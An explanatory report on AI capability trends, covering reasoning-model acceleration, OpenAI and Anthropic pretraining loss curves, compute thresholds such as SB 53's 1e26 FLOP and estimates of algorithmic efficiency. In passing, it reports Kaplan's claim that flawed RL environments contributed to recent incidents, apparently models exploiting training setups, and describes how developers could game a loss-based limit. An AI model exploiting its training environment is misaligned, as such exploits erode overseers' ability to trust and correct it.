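The best fit puts the bend in April 2024, with a 90% interval ending on 19 August, but OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning models until September. The bend is probably early because the two lines had to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as a faster rise, connected lines can't show the jump, so the best fit has to start climbing early.

A later analysis by Epoch AI fitted separate trend lines to reasoning models and other models, so the lines did not have to meet. They are almost five points apart in September 2024 and, if extended backward, would cross in about February 2024, months before the first reasoning model came out. The April date is therefore weak evidence that something other than reasoning models caused the acceleration.

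Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the idea of a jump. The researchers repeatedly fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data on four measures of capability, then checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. On three of the measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain.

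The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning task, without outside tools. Developers have not focused their RL on tasks like this. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone undetected.

The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer and RL is easiest to apply. Progress on all three could speed up together without equal progress in areas such as legal advice or management. The 2024 change is a breakthrough as measured, but it may be narrower than a single index suggests.

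The acceleration also reached companies at different times. In November 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, separated the ECI scores by developer and found that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once and then took the lead, so the frontier's rate of improvement did not double twice.

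The scores in Epoch AI's data are broadly consistent with this. OpenAI's best score rose by only 3 points in the 17 months between GPT-4 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, then by more than 7 points a month later with o1-mini. Anthropic's scores rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

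nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same boost from RL at large scale, and that Anthropic simply got it later. One difficulty is that Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025 and already scored 7.5 points more than its predecessor. The explanation works only if Anthropic adopted the method then but did not scale it up until months afterward. METR instead attributes most of the later acceleration to AI systems doing AI research, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

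If nostalgebraist is right, the order in which companies learned to use one method explains much of who led in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI was first, which gave it the lead for over a year, but Anthropic then got a similar boost from the method and passed OpenAI.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was a very large model with little reasoning training. GPT-5 followed in August and scored 12 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT model to use less than its predecessor.

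It is hard to say how much less compute GPT-5 used than GPT-4.5, because estimates for GPT-4.5 differ by almost a factor of ten. Epoch AI estimated 6.4e25 FLOP from GPT-4.5's benchmark scores, which is about the same as the 6.6e25 estimated for GPT-5. But this method could underestimate GPT-4.5's compute, because it assumes that a model performs about as well as its compute would predict. A large model with disappointing scores would therefore look like a smaller one. When Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

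Estimates based on hardware suggest a larger training run for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40% of peak speed, that is 1.2e26 to 5.6e26 FLOP. The forum essay *How to update if pre-training is dead* gets 3e26 by assuming 100,000 chips for three months. These figures deserve more weight because they don't depend on how well the model turned out. If GPT-4.5 used 3e26 FLOP, GPT-5 used about a fifth as much. But the estimate for GPT-5 ranges from 2e25 to 2e26, so the true ratio could be quite different.

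Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains why OpenAI would have done this. Before September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. Epoch AI roughly estimates that reasoning training made this later stage effective enough for a developer to cut pretraining compute by a factor of ten and still get the same performance. In its example, the cost of pretraining a model falls from $200 million to $20 million, while the cost of later training stays at $2 million.

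Applying the same training to GPT-4.5 could have produced an even better model, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. A larger model generates its attempts during RL more slowly and at greater cost. OpenAI would also have needed more experiments to make the training work at that size, and more good problems to train on. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and people had expected something called GPT-5 since November 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, although OpenAI could have got that benefit by distilling a larger one.

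GPT-4.5 probably began as an attempt at GPT-5. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI seems to have found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model, and called this "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective.

The larger run did improve GPT-4.5, which scored almost 138 on the ECI, the highest of any model without reasoning training and about two points above the trend for such models. Scaling still produced gains at the old rate, but that was no longer enough to compete with reasoning training. OpenAI's o1, with a much smaller base model, had reached 143 two months earlier.

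The compute needed for an advance has varied widely across the GPT series. On Epoch AI's extended index, InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, scores about 105, GPT-4 about 126 and GPT-5 150. GPT-4 used about 68 times as much training compute as InstructGPT and scored 21 points higher, while GPT-5 used only about 3 times as much as GPT-4 and scored 24 points higher. The InstructGPT score is very uncertain because few benchmarks cover that model. Still, Epoch AI found dramatic improvements at both steps on the benchmarks that people cared about at the time.

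GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern in which most of the best models from the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, even though the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. At that pace, a developer that had always trained the largest model would have reached more than 50 times GPT-4's compute.

Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. Developers were increasing the compute for later-stage training about tenfold every four months, and further increases would add much more to total compute once that stage made up a large share of it. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would use far more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5 too. OpenAI had also been building data centres throughout, so it could do a much larger run once its researchers knew how to use one.

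### The runs that nobody lists

Any list of breakthroughs leaves out failed attempts, and including them could change the pattern. One way to check is to count how many of the largest training runs produced a breakthrough.

In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates released Falcon-180B, which had 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Training it took about 3.8e24 FLOP, 4.5 times as much as Meta used for Llama 2-70B, released two months earlier. Falcon scores 112 on the ECI and Llama 2-70B scores 114. The scores are too imprecise to show which model was better, but Falcon had no visible lead despite the extra compute.

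xAI's Grok 3 is a more important example. It was the first model that Epoch AI put above 1e26 FLOP, with an estimate of 4.6e26. At 139 points it was slightly ahead of GPT-4.5 but behind o1, which had about a tenth of the compute. Grok 4 probably used about 5e26 FLOP and scored 147, three points below GPT-5, which came out a month later with perhaps an eighth as much. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was another very large model that did not clearly beat its best rivals.

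All of these runs were of some use. Grok 3, for example, moved xAI from far behind to near the frontier less than two years after the company was founded. But a forecaster who looks only at GPT-3 and GPT-4 will overestimate how reliably the largest run produces the best model.

Outsiders know even less about large runs that developers abandon. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, calls it common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years before a successful model in early 2026. If so, the total compute used to reach that success includes the failed attempts, which estimates of a final training run leave out.

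Small-scale failures are even harder to count. Epoch AI's database includes a model if it set a benchmark record, attracted more than a thousand citations, had over a million monthly users, was historically important or cost more than a million dollars. An expensive failure can therefore be included if its developer announced it, but a cheaper one has to meet one of the other criteria. The transformer is in the database because it worked, while most of the many other designs that researchers tried with similar amounts of compute are not. The transformer's 2.3e19 FLOP covers only the training of the successful design, and a small group's chance of finding the next such design is much lower than a list of successes suggests.

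When the transformer was introduced in June 2017, it was an improvement in machine translation. It became the foundation of modern AI because other researchers, with far more compute, kept finding that it improved as they enlarged it. GPT-3 used more than 10,000 times the training compute of the original transformer. Calling the transformer a low-compute breakthrough in hindsight leaves out the later training runs that showed why it mattered. A method that a university group has already published, but that nobody has yet tried at scale, may one day prove important in the same way.

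## What the laboratories' own loss curves show

Until late 2026, outsiders had to guess how fast pretraining was improving, because the leading developers did not publish their loss measurements. On 22 November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December, and one of its founders disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 1e26 FLOP. These figures are the best evidence so far on whether the latest advances needed bigger training runs.

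### OpenAI's thirteen models

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, presented the measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large collection of text. If so, progress in prediction should be a good guide to progress in AI generally. He also wants developers to set common limits based partly on this measure, and to stay within each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. One drawback of publishing the numbers is that competitors now have a clearer idea of where OpenAI stands.

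OpenAI kept a fixed sample of code from its own codebase out of training, then measured how well 13 models predicted that code after pretraining alone. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of L means a model typically gave the correct next token a probability of e^−L.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
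| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 40% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| First model with major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |

The first two losses and the last one come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the others from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). All are approximate.

GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, in March 2023, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Of the models released in between, only GPT-4.5, which had a much larger training run, had a clearly lower loss. Yet OpenAI's models improved enormously over those years, so most of the improvement must have come from later stages of training and longer reasoning.

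Pretraining methods may have improved even though the loss stayed flat. OpenAI could have used better methods to reach the same loss with a smaller model, which would be cheaper to run and to train with RL. The table supports the assumption that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, since their losses are the same.

Then the loss began to fall again. *Don't Worry About the Vase* dates the change to GPT-5.3 and describes a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. Raschka takes the curve as evidence that pretraining has not plateaued.

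### A break in February 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for the evaluation group METR. They plotted each model's loss against its release date and fitted two connected straight lines, which met in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 per year before that date and by 0.156 per year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model, which has a lower loss than any released model.

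According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one.

The factor of seven is uncertain, however. METR has since put it at four to ten, depending on the trend line, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The steeper line covers only about nine months of releases, and the flatter one averages over two very different periods.

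Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and then barely changed for almost three years. It fell about half as fast as in 2026 if measured from the first GPT-3.5 models in March 2022, a year before GPT-4, but faster than in 2026 if measured from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The 2026 decline is therefore unusual mainly compared with the long flat period before it.

### Compute, methods or measurement

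In terms of effective compute, a lower loss must come from more training compute or from better methods and data, unless the way loss is measured has changed.

OpenAI certainly had more compute by 2026, since it had kept building data centres. GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so part of the decline in loss was a return to a level OpenAI had already reached.

But GPT-4.5's loss suggests that compute can't explain the whole drop. GPT-4.5 used perhaps 14 times the training compute of GPT-4, and its loss was only 0.034 lower. From GPT-4.5 to the model with the mathematical results, loss fell by another 0.116, more than three times as much. Each further increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before, so at GPT-4.5's efficiency OpenAI would have needed thousands of times more compute for that second drop. Even the lowest estimate of GPT-4.5's compute implies a factor of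 over 40. Either OpenAI's methods improved a great deal, or GPT-4.5 had a problem that OpenAI later fixed.

Both could be true, and in gw's account they are. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming together at once. According to gw, OpenAI solved the problems that had kept it from scaling up pretraining, then applied the ordinary research progress made in the meantime and used its spare compute for several larger runs in succession. Spud and the model behind a major mathematical result are about five or six months apart. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so there was time for a new one.

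gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out. It does explain the timing well. If the improvements accumulated over several years, the average since GPT-4 is a better guide to the underlying pace than the slope in 2026. Loss fell by 0.15 in roughly three and a half years, or about 0.04 a year. At that pace OpenAI would need about a year and a half to get from 0.76 to 0.70.

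AI systems may have begun to speed up the research that improves them. A loss curve can't confirm this, because a better training method lowers the loss by the same amount whether a person or a model thought of it. Evidence from inside the companies could be more conclusive, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

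According to nostalgebraist, benchmark scores accelerated because each company scaled up RL at a different time. That can't explain OpenAI's falling loss either, because OpenAI measured the loss before RL began.

Toby Ord is concerned that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. Another concern is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for the change.

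If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the whole sample exactly as well as before has the same total loss spread over fewer tokens. Its average loss per token rises by about 5%, from 0.91 to 0.96. An uncorrected change of this size could have hidden several years of slow improvement after GPT-4. In that case, the decline in loss would be steadier than it looks, and the break in 2026 less sharp. GPT-4.5's gain over GPT-4 would also be larger than it looks, which would weaken the case against compute. But the tokenizer changed in 2024, so it can't have produced the drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2.

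The choice of test data could have made the models' overall improvement look larger than it was. If OpenAI's newer training data contains more code that resembles its own codebase, the models would predict the test sample better without improving as much at everything else.

Anthropic's curve partly eases this worry, because Anthropic measured its models on different code. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

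That pattern fits gw's account, since a company that never stalled would have less of a backlog to release. It fits less well with AI research help as the main cause, unless OpenAI got much more out of that help than Anthropic did. Still, Anthropic's curve does seem to have steepened a little, and a backlog at OpenAI can't explain that. It is most plausible that pretraining did speed up, mainly because methods improved and earlier problems were fixed, and that a sevenfold acceleration overstates the change in the underlying pace.

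### Why benchmark scores show no such break

According to METR, neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break at the point where loss would have started falling several times faster, although capability might have been expected to speed up too. The ECI accelerated in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was flat. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind METR's index.

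Three METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December. As Techkoll summarises it, models differ in how well they predict text and how well they use extra output tokens, for example by reasoning for longer. Models can use many tokens on both indexes, so a model can score higher even if its pretraining loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models have relied on the two abilities in different proportions over time.

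For example, suppose that better prediction added 2 ECI points in 2025 and 9 in 2026, while better use of tokens added 12 in 2025 and 5 in 2026. The index would rise by 14 points in both years and stay on a straight line, even though loss had started falling much faster.

The difficulty is that the two changes have to cancel almost exactly. OpenAI may have moved researchers and compute from one to the other, but METR offers its explanation only as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its full reports. A simpler reason may also be that a trend line through the best scores from any developer could easily miss a change at OpenAI. nostalgebraist found that Anthropic had taken over the ECI frontier after its own speed-up in late 2025.

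### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Anthropic's curve begins with the first Claude in 2023 and ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model has a much lower loss and scores well above Claude Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's capability index. Each company measures loss on its own code, so a lower loss at one company is no evidence that it is ahead. For this reason, oaoage cautions that readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not the values.

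Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't measure what RL adds. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. OpenAI's models show this more clearly, since GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, as 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains. Anthropic's scores for these four OpenAI models are within about two points of their ECI scores, so the choice of index makes little difference here.

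Kaplan also argues that a developer could easily get round a limit by changing the training setup so that the measured loss gets worse while the model stays just as strong. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies toward more RL, which he considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, the tasks and settings in which a model practises, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

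Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that ECI scores among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss rise 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores overall. The 95% interval is 35% to 75%. The result was about the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or a mixture. So roughly half of the progress in these models seems to have come from something other than better prediction. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to closed models, and their developers might get more from RL if a limit left them no other way to improve.

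### Frontier models below 1e26 FLOP

On the day Kaplan's article appeared, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and chief architect, said that people often overestimate how much compute Anthropic's models take to train. According to 机器之心, McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 1e26 FLOP each, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many used far less. McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

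xAI's Grok 4, with probably about 5e26 FLOP and an ECI score of 147 in July 2025, is a useful comparison. By that November the best score was already 154, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. A Claude model that advanced the ECI frontier in 2026 had to beat 154. If it used less than 1e26 FLOP, it gained at least seven points on Grok 4 with less than a fifth of the training compute. McCandlish may have had another measure of the frontier in mind, but the gap is large enough to suggest that better algorithms and data, including better RL, did most of the work.

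A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus similarly says that a very large part of the field's recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of compute. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the comment, which Tenobrus made in a personal capacity.

Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN that McCandlish's statement allows "most" models to be below 1e26 FLOP while the largest are well above it. Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, having used more, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. The models below 1e26 FLOP would then be some of the earlier Opus releases and everything smaller. So Fable 5.2, which set the ECI record in November, could still have needed a much larger run than its predecessors.

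The figure also covers only the compute used to train each model, not research compute. If Anthropic trained a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, the figure would also omit the larger model's compute. A competitor with enough chips for a run of 9e25 FLOP would therefore still need to know how Anthropic got such a capable model from that much compute.

### Rules that start at 1e26 FLOP

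Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 1e26 operations, counting later stages such as RL. If McCandlish is right, most of the Claude models from 2026 fall below that threshold, even though some of them advanced the frontier.

Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were basing their rules on the assumption that more advanced AI would come from larger pretraining runs, while developers were turning to other approaches, such as longer reasoning. Counting RL compute addresses part of that problem, but it doesn't help when better methods reduce the total compute needed.

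International agreements that rely on monitoring large groups of chips face the same difficulty. backslashN's example is Plan A, a proposal under which developers could safely publish better algorithms because inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. Even a cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish a 1e26 FLOP run in under ten months. Inspectors would have to watch many more clusters, and each improvement in methods would add to the number.

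Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 1e25 FLOP instead. That would include GPT-4 and probably most of the models McCandlish had in mind. It would also cover any developer who can spend about $10 million renting chips for a training run, including many whose models are far behind the frontier. It would solve the problem only for a while, because once training becomes ten times as efficient, a developer can do with 1e25 FLOP what used to take 1e26.

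## How better methods lower the compute required

Better methods are probably the main reason Anthropic could keep most of its 2026 Claude models below 1e26 FLOP. A developer can save compute by improving the design of the network, the procedure that adjusts its parameters, the training text, the balance between model size and the amount of text, or the reinforcement learning that follows. Estimates of the yearly savings range from 1.3 times to 60 times, largely because researchers measure different things.

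### Where the savings come from

The easiest saving to calculate comes from better balancing model size against the amount of training text. DeepMind used 5e23 FLOP to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, the shortage of text added 0.132 to Gopher's loss, while its limited size added 0.050. For a model with 46 billion parameters trained on 910 billion tokens, those penalties would have been 0.088 for text and 0.095 for size, about the same total. Training it would have taken 2.5e23 FLOP, so DeepMind could have matched Gopher's loss with half the compute by training a smaller model on more text.

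Changes to a network's design can also save compute. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the network's parts. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token, so each token takes roughly a tenth of the compute it would in an ordinary model of the same size. The real saving is smaller, because the ordinary model would learn more from the same text. Steven Byrnes (2026) estimates the saving at a factor of two or three in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

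The optimizer is the procedure that uses a model's errors to adjust its parameters. A better one reaches the same loss in fewer steps. Byrnes groups optimizers with architecture and estimates that all such improvements since 2018, apart from the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, have together raised training efficiency less than tenfold, or about 30% a year.

Better data may have reduced the compute required more than better algorithms have. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, whereas developers now filter text for quality, pay experts to write examples and use AI models to generate more. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that forecasters credit algorithms with much of what better data achieved. Millidge bases this on experience and offers little detailed evidence.

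Distillation gives some of the largest compute savings. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). But the 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, which had to be trained first.

Reinforcement learning can save compute too, as it did for GPT-5. On some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

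Other improvements lower costs without reducing the number of operations. FlashAttention, for example, reorganises part of the transformer's calculation so that chips spend less time moving data. Byrnes notes that it made some training setups three times as fast. Such savings are limited because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time.

### How researchers estimate the rate

The standard reference is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, published by Epoch AI in 2024. It uses results for 231 language models, going back to 2012, to fit formulas in which performance depends on model size, training data and date. It found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance had halved about every 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), a 2.8-fold reduction per year (1.8 to 5.3). By the same analysis, the transformer was worth almost two years of ordinary progress in methods,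 and the Chinchilla correction was worth 8 to 16 months.

Compute and methods improved together over those years, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The researchers tried dozens of formulas and got widely different rates. They also left out everything after pretraining.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues got round part of this problem with Meta's Llama models. Within each Llama family, Meta used the same methods and data but different amounts of compute, so differences between the models show what compute does by itself. The researchers assumed that

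capability = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the effect of compute and b is the quality of the methods. Twelve Llama models from three families gave an average k of 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer with unchanged methods would have had to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, to get the same improvement. Methods therefore became about six times as efficient each year.

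The weak point is k, because a small error in it has a large effect on the result. Using Llama 2 alone gives a rate of 4× a year, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×. Across the three families, the estimates range from 1× to 50×. Following the most efficient models at each date instead of the most capable ones raised the central estimate to 9× a year.

A simpler method is to choose a level of capability and track the smallest training run that has reached it. Aaron Scher did this for models from 2023 to 2025 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), using Epoch AI's compute estimates and an index of ten benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The compute required fell by a factor of about 60 a year on a weighted average across capability levels, and the median was 16. Taking other research into account, Scher's best guess is 20, with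 an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

Two Alibaba models show that such rates are possible. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the training compute needed for the same performance would fall about 40-fold in a year. But the newer model generates so many more tokens that it costs more to run.

One critic objected that the estimate depended on using Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B as starting points. Their developers are widely thought to have used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model looks efficient by comparison. When Scher reran the analysis without those two models, the average fell to 44-fold a year and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that the two models had not accounted for the result.

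The critic's broader doubt is harder to answer, because the estimated yearly fall in required compute ranges from 2-fold to 30,000-fold across capability levels. The series behind the highest figure starts with Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute, although training had not become ten times as efficient in that week. Even without Grok 3, the estimate for that level is more than 3,000-fold a year. The method also uses the smallest training run at each level, so a model whose compute has been underestimated can easily set the trend. Still, when both forecast the next year's fall in compute for one capability level, Scher expected 20-fold and the critic about 13-fold.

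Prices provide another kind of evidence. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated the cost of running models on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the price per token. Using 138 prices for 93 models on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, it found that the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year between April 2024 and October 2025.

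Part of that decline came from companies cutting their margins and from cheaper chips. To remove the effect of margins, the researchers looked at open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. They then adjusted for the fall in hardware prices. They attribute the remaining decline, about threefold a year, to better algorithms. This is a saving in inference compute, and a method that reduces the compute needed to run a model does not necessarily reduce the compute needed to train it.

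In Epoch AI's newest overall estimate, from February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed the earlier work and guessed that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. The guess is higher than the 2024 figure partly because it covers later stages of training as well as pretraining. Ho calls the evidence shoddy and says the number might change from day to day.

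| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Pretraining compute for a given performance | 2.8 times | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute for a given capability, from frontier models | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Inference compute for a given score | 3 times | |
| MIRI, 2025 | Smallest training run at a given level | 16 or 60 times | 2 to 200 |
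| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training compute for a given capability | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

Other summaries are more cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the yearly improvement at 2 to 6 times. Tadepalli (2026) needed such a rate to model automated AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, and found that sources disagreed about it more than about any other input, by a factor of ten.

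### Byrnes's objection to the usual figures

Three of the best-known figures are close together. Epoch AI's 2024 rate is 2.8 times a year, Gundlach and colleagues' rate for inference is 3, and Dario Amodei has guessed about 4. Byrnes thinks these figures describe three separate things and are close only by coincidence.

On this account, Epoch AI's figure mostly reflects the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Both help more in larger runs, so their measured benefit kept growing as developers scaled up, even in years when nobody improved the methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, supports this with experiments. Earlier work had estimated a 22,000-fold efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023, but at small scales the experiments could account for a gain of less than 100-fold.

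Byrnes attributes the fall in inference compute mainly to distillation. As the best models improve, so do the small models trained on their outputs.

Amodei's figure puzzles Byrnes most. A fourfold gain each year for seven years compounds to about 16,000-fold, far more than Byrnes can find in published improvements. Byrnes suspects that some of it is double counting. Suppose a laboratory runs its chips at 60% of their peak speed, then buys many more, and utilisation falls to 40% because the chips have to wait for one another. If engineers get it back to 60%, the laboratory could record a 1.5-fold gain from better methods. But utilisation has only returned to its original level, so anyone who multiplied the growth in chips by 1.5 would count part of the improvement twice.

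As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73 seven years later, which is about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests this split:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better architecture and optimizer | 5 |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5 |
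| Better data | 8 |
| Total | 600 |

Only the improvements in architecture, optimizer and data reduce the number of FLOP required. Together they reduced it by a factor of 40 in seven years, or 1.7 per year. The split between these improvements and the others is a guess, and Byrnes, who has never trained a language model, presents the whole argument as a quick attempt. Nanochat is also tiny compared with a frontier model, and some methods may save much more compute at larger scales.

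Ho accepts much of this. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a rate of 10 times a year would make the newer model's training about a million times as efficient. Their designs don't differ nearly enough to explain that. Ho thinks better data and larger training runs explain most of the measured gain, although even these may not be enough. But larger runs can't explain why capabilities also improved over the previous year, when training compute grew little.

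Whether a compute saving comes from an algorithm or from data matters for cost, but not for a forecast of compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments for reinforcement learning. A developer that replaces compute with expert-written examples uses fewer FLOP but may not spend much less. A competitor can copy a published algorithm for free, but has to buy or generate its own data.

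### New capabilities and old ones

Scher's estimate is for catching up to a level that another model has already reached. The compute needed to reach a new level for the first time can fall at a different rate, as distillation shows. If the best model in the world took 1e25 FLOP to train, other developers might match it with 1e24 by distilling it. Distillation alone would not let anyone build a better model with 1e25, because there is no stronger model to learn from.

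Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured both kinds of progress in one dataset of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much training compute, release date and developer each contributed to a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They used release date as a proxy for methods that spread through the whole field. These methods became 7.5 times as efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5 times a year.

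The compute needed to reach a level of performance that earlier models had reached fell faster. The smallest training run by a major developer that passed a low threshold on the exam shrank 50-fold in about two years, or roughly 7-fold a year. When the researchers included small developers, it shrank almost 8,000-fold, or at least 60-fold a year, which is close to Scher's highest estimate. Many small developers build on models that others have trained, so part of the difference may be compute that their figures omit.

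Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute, which grew about 5,000-fold among the top models in their data. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute.

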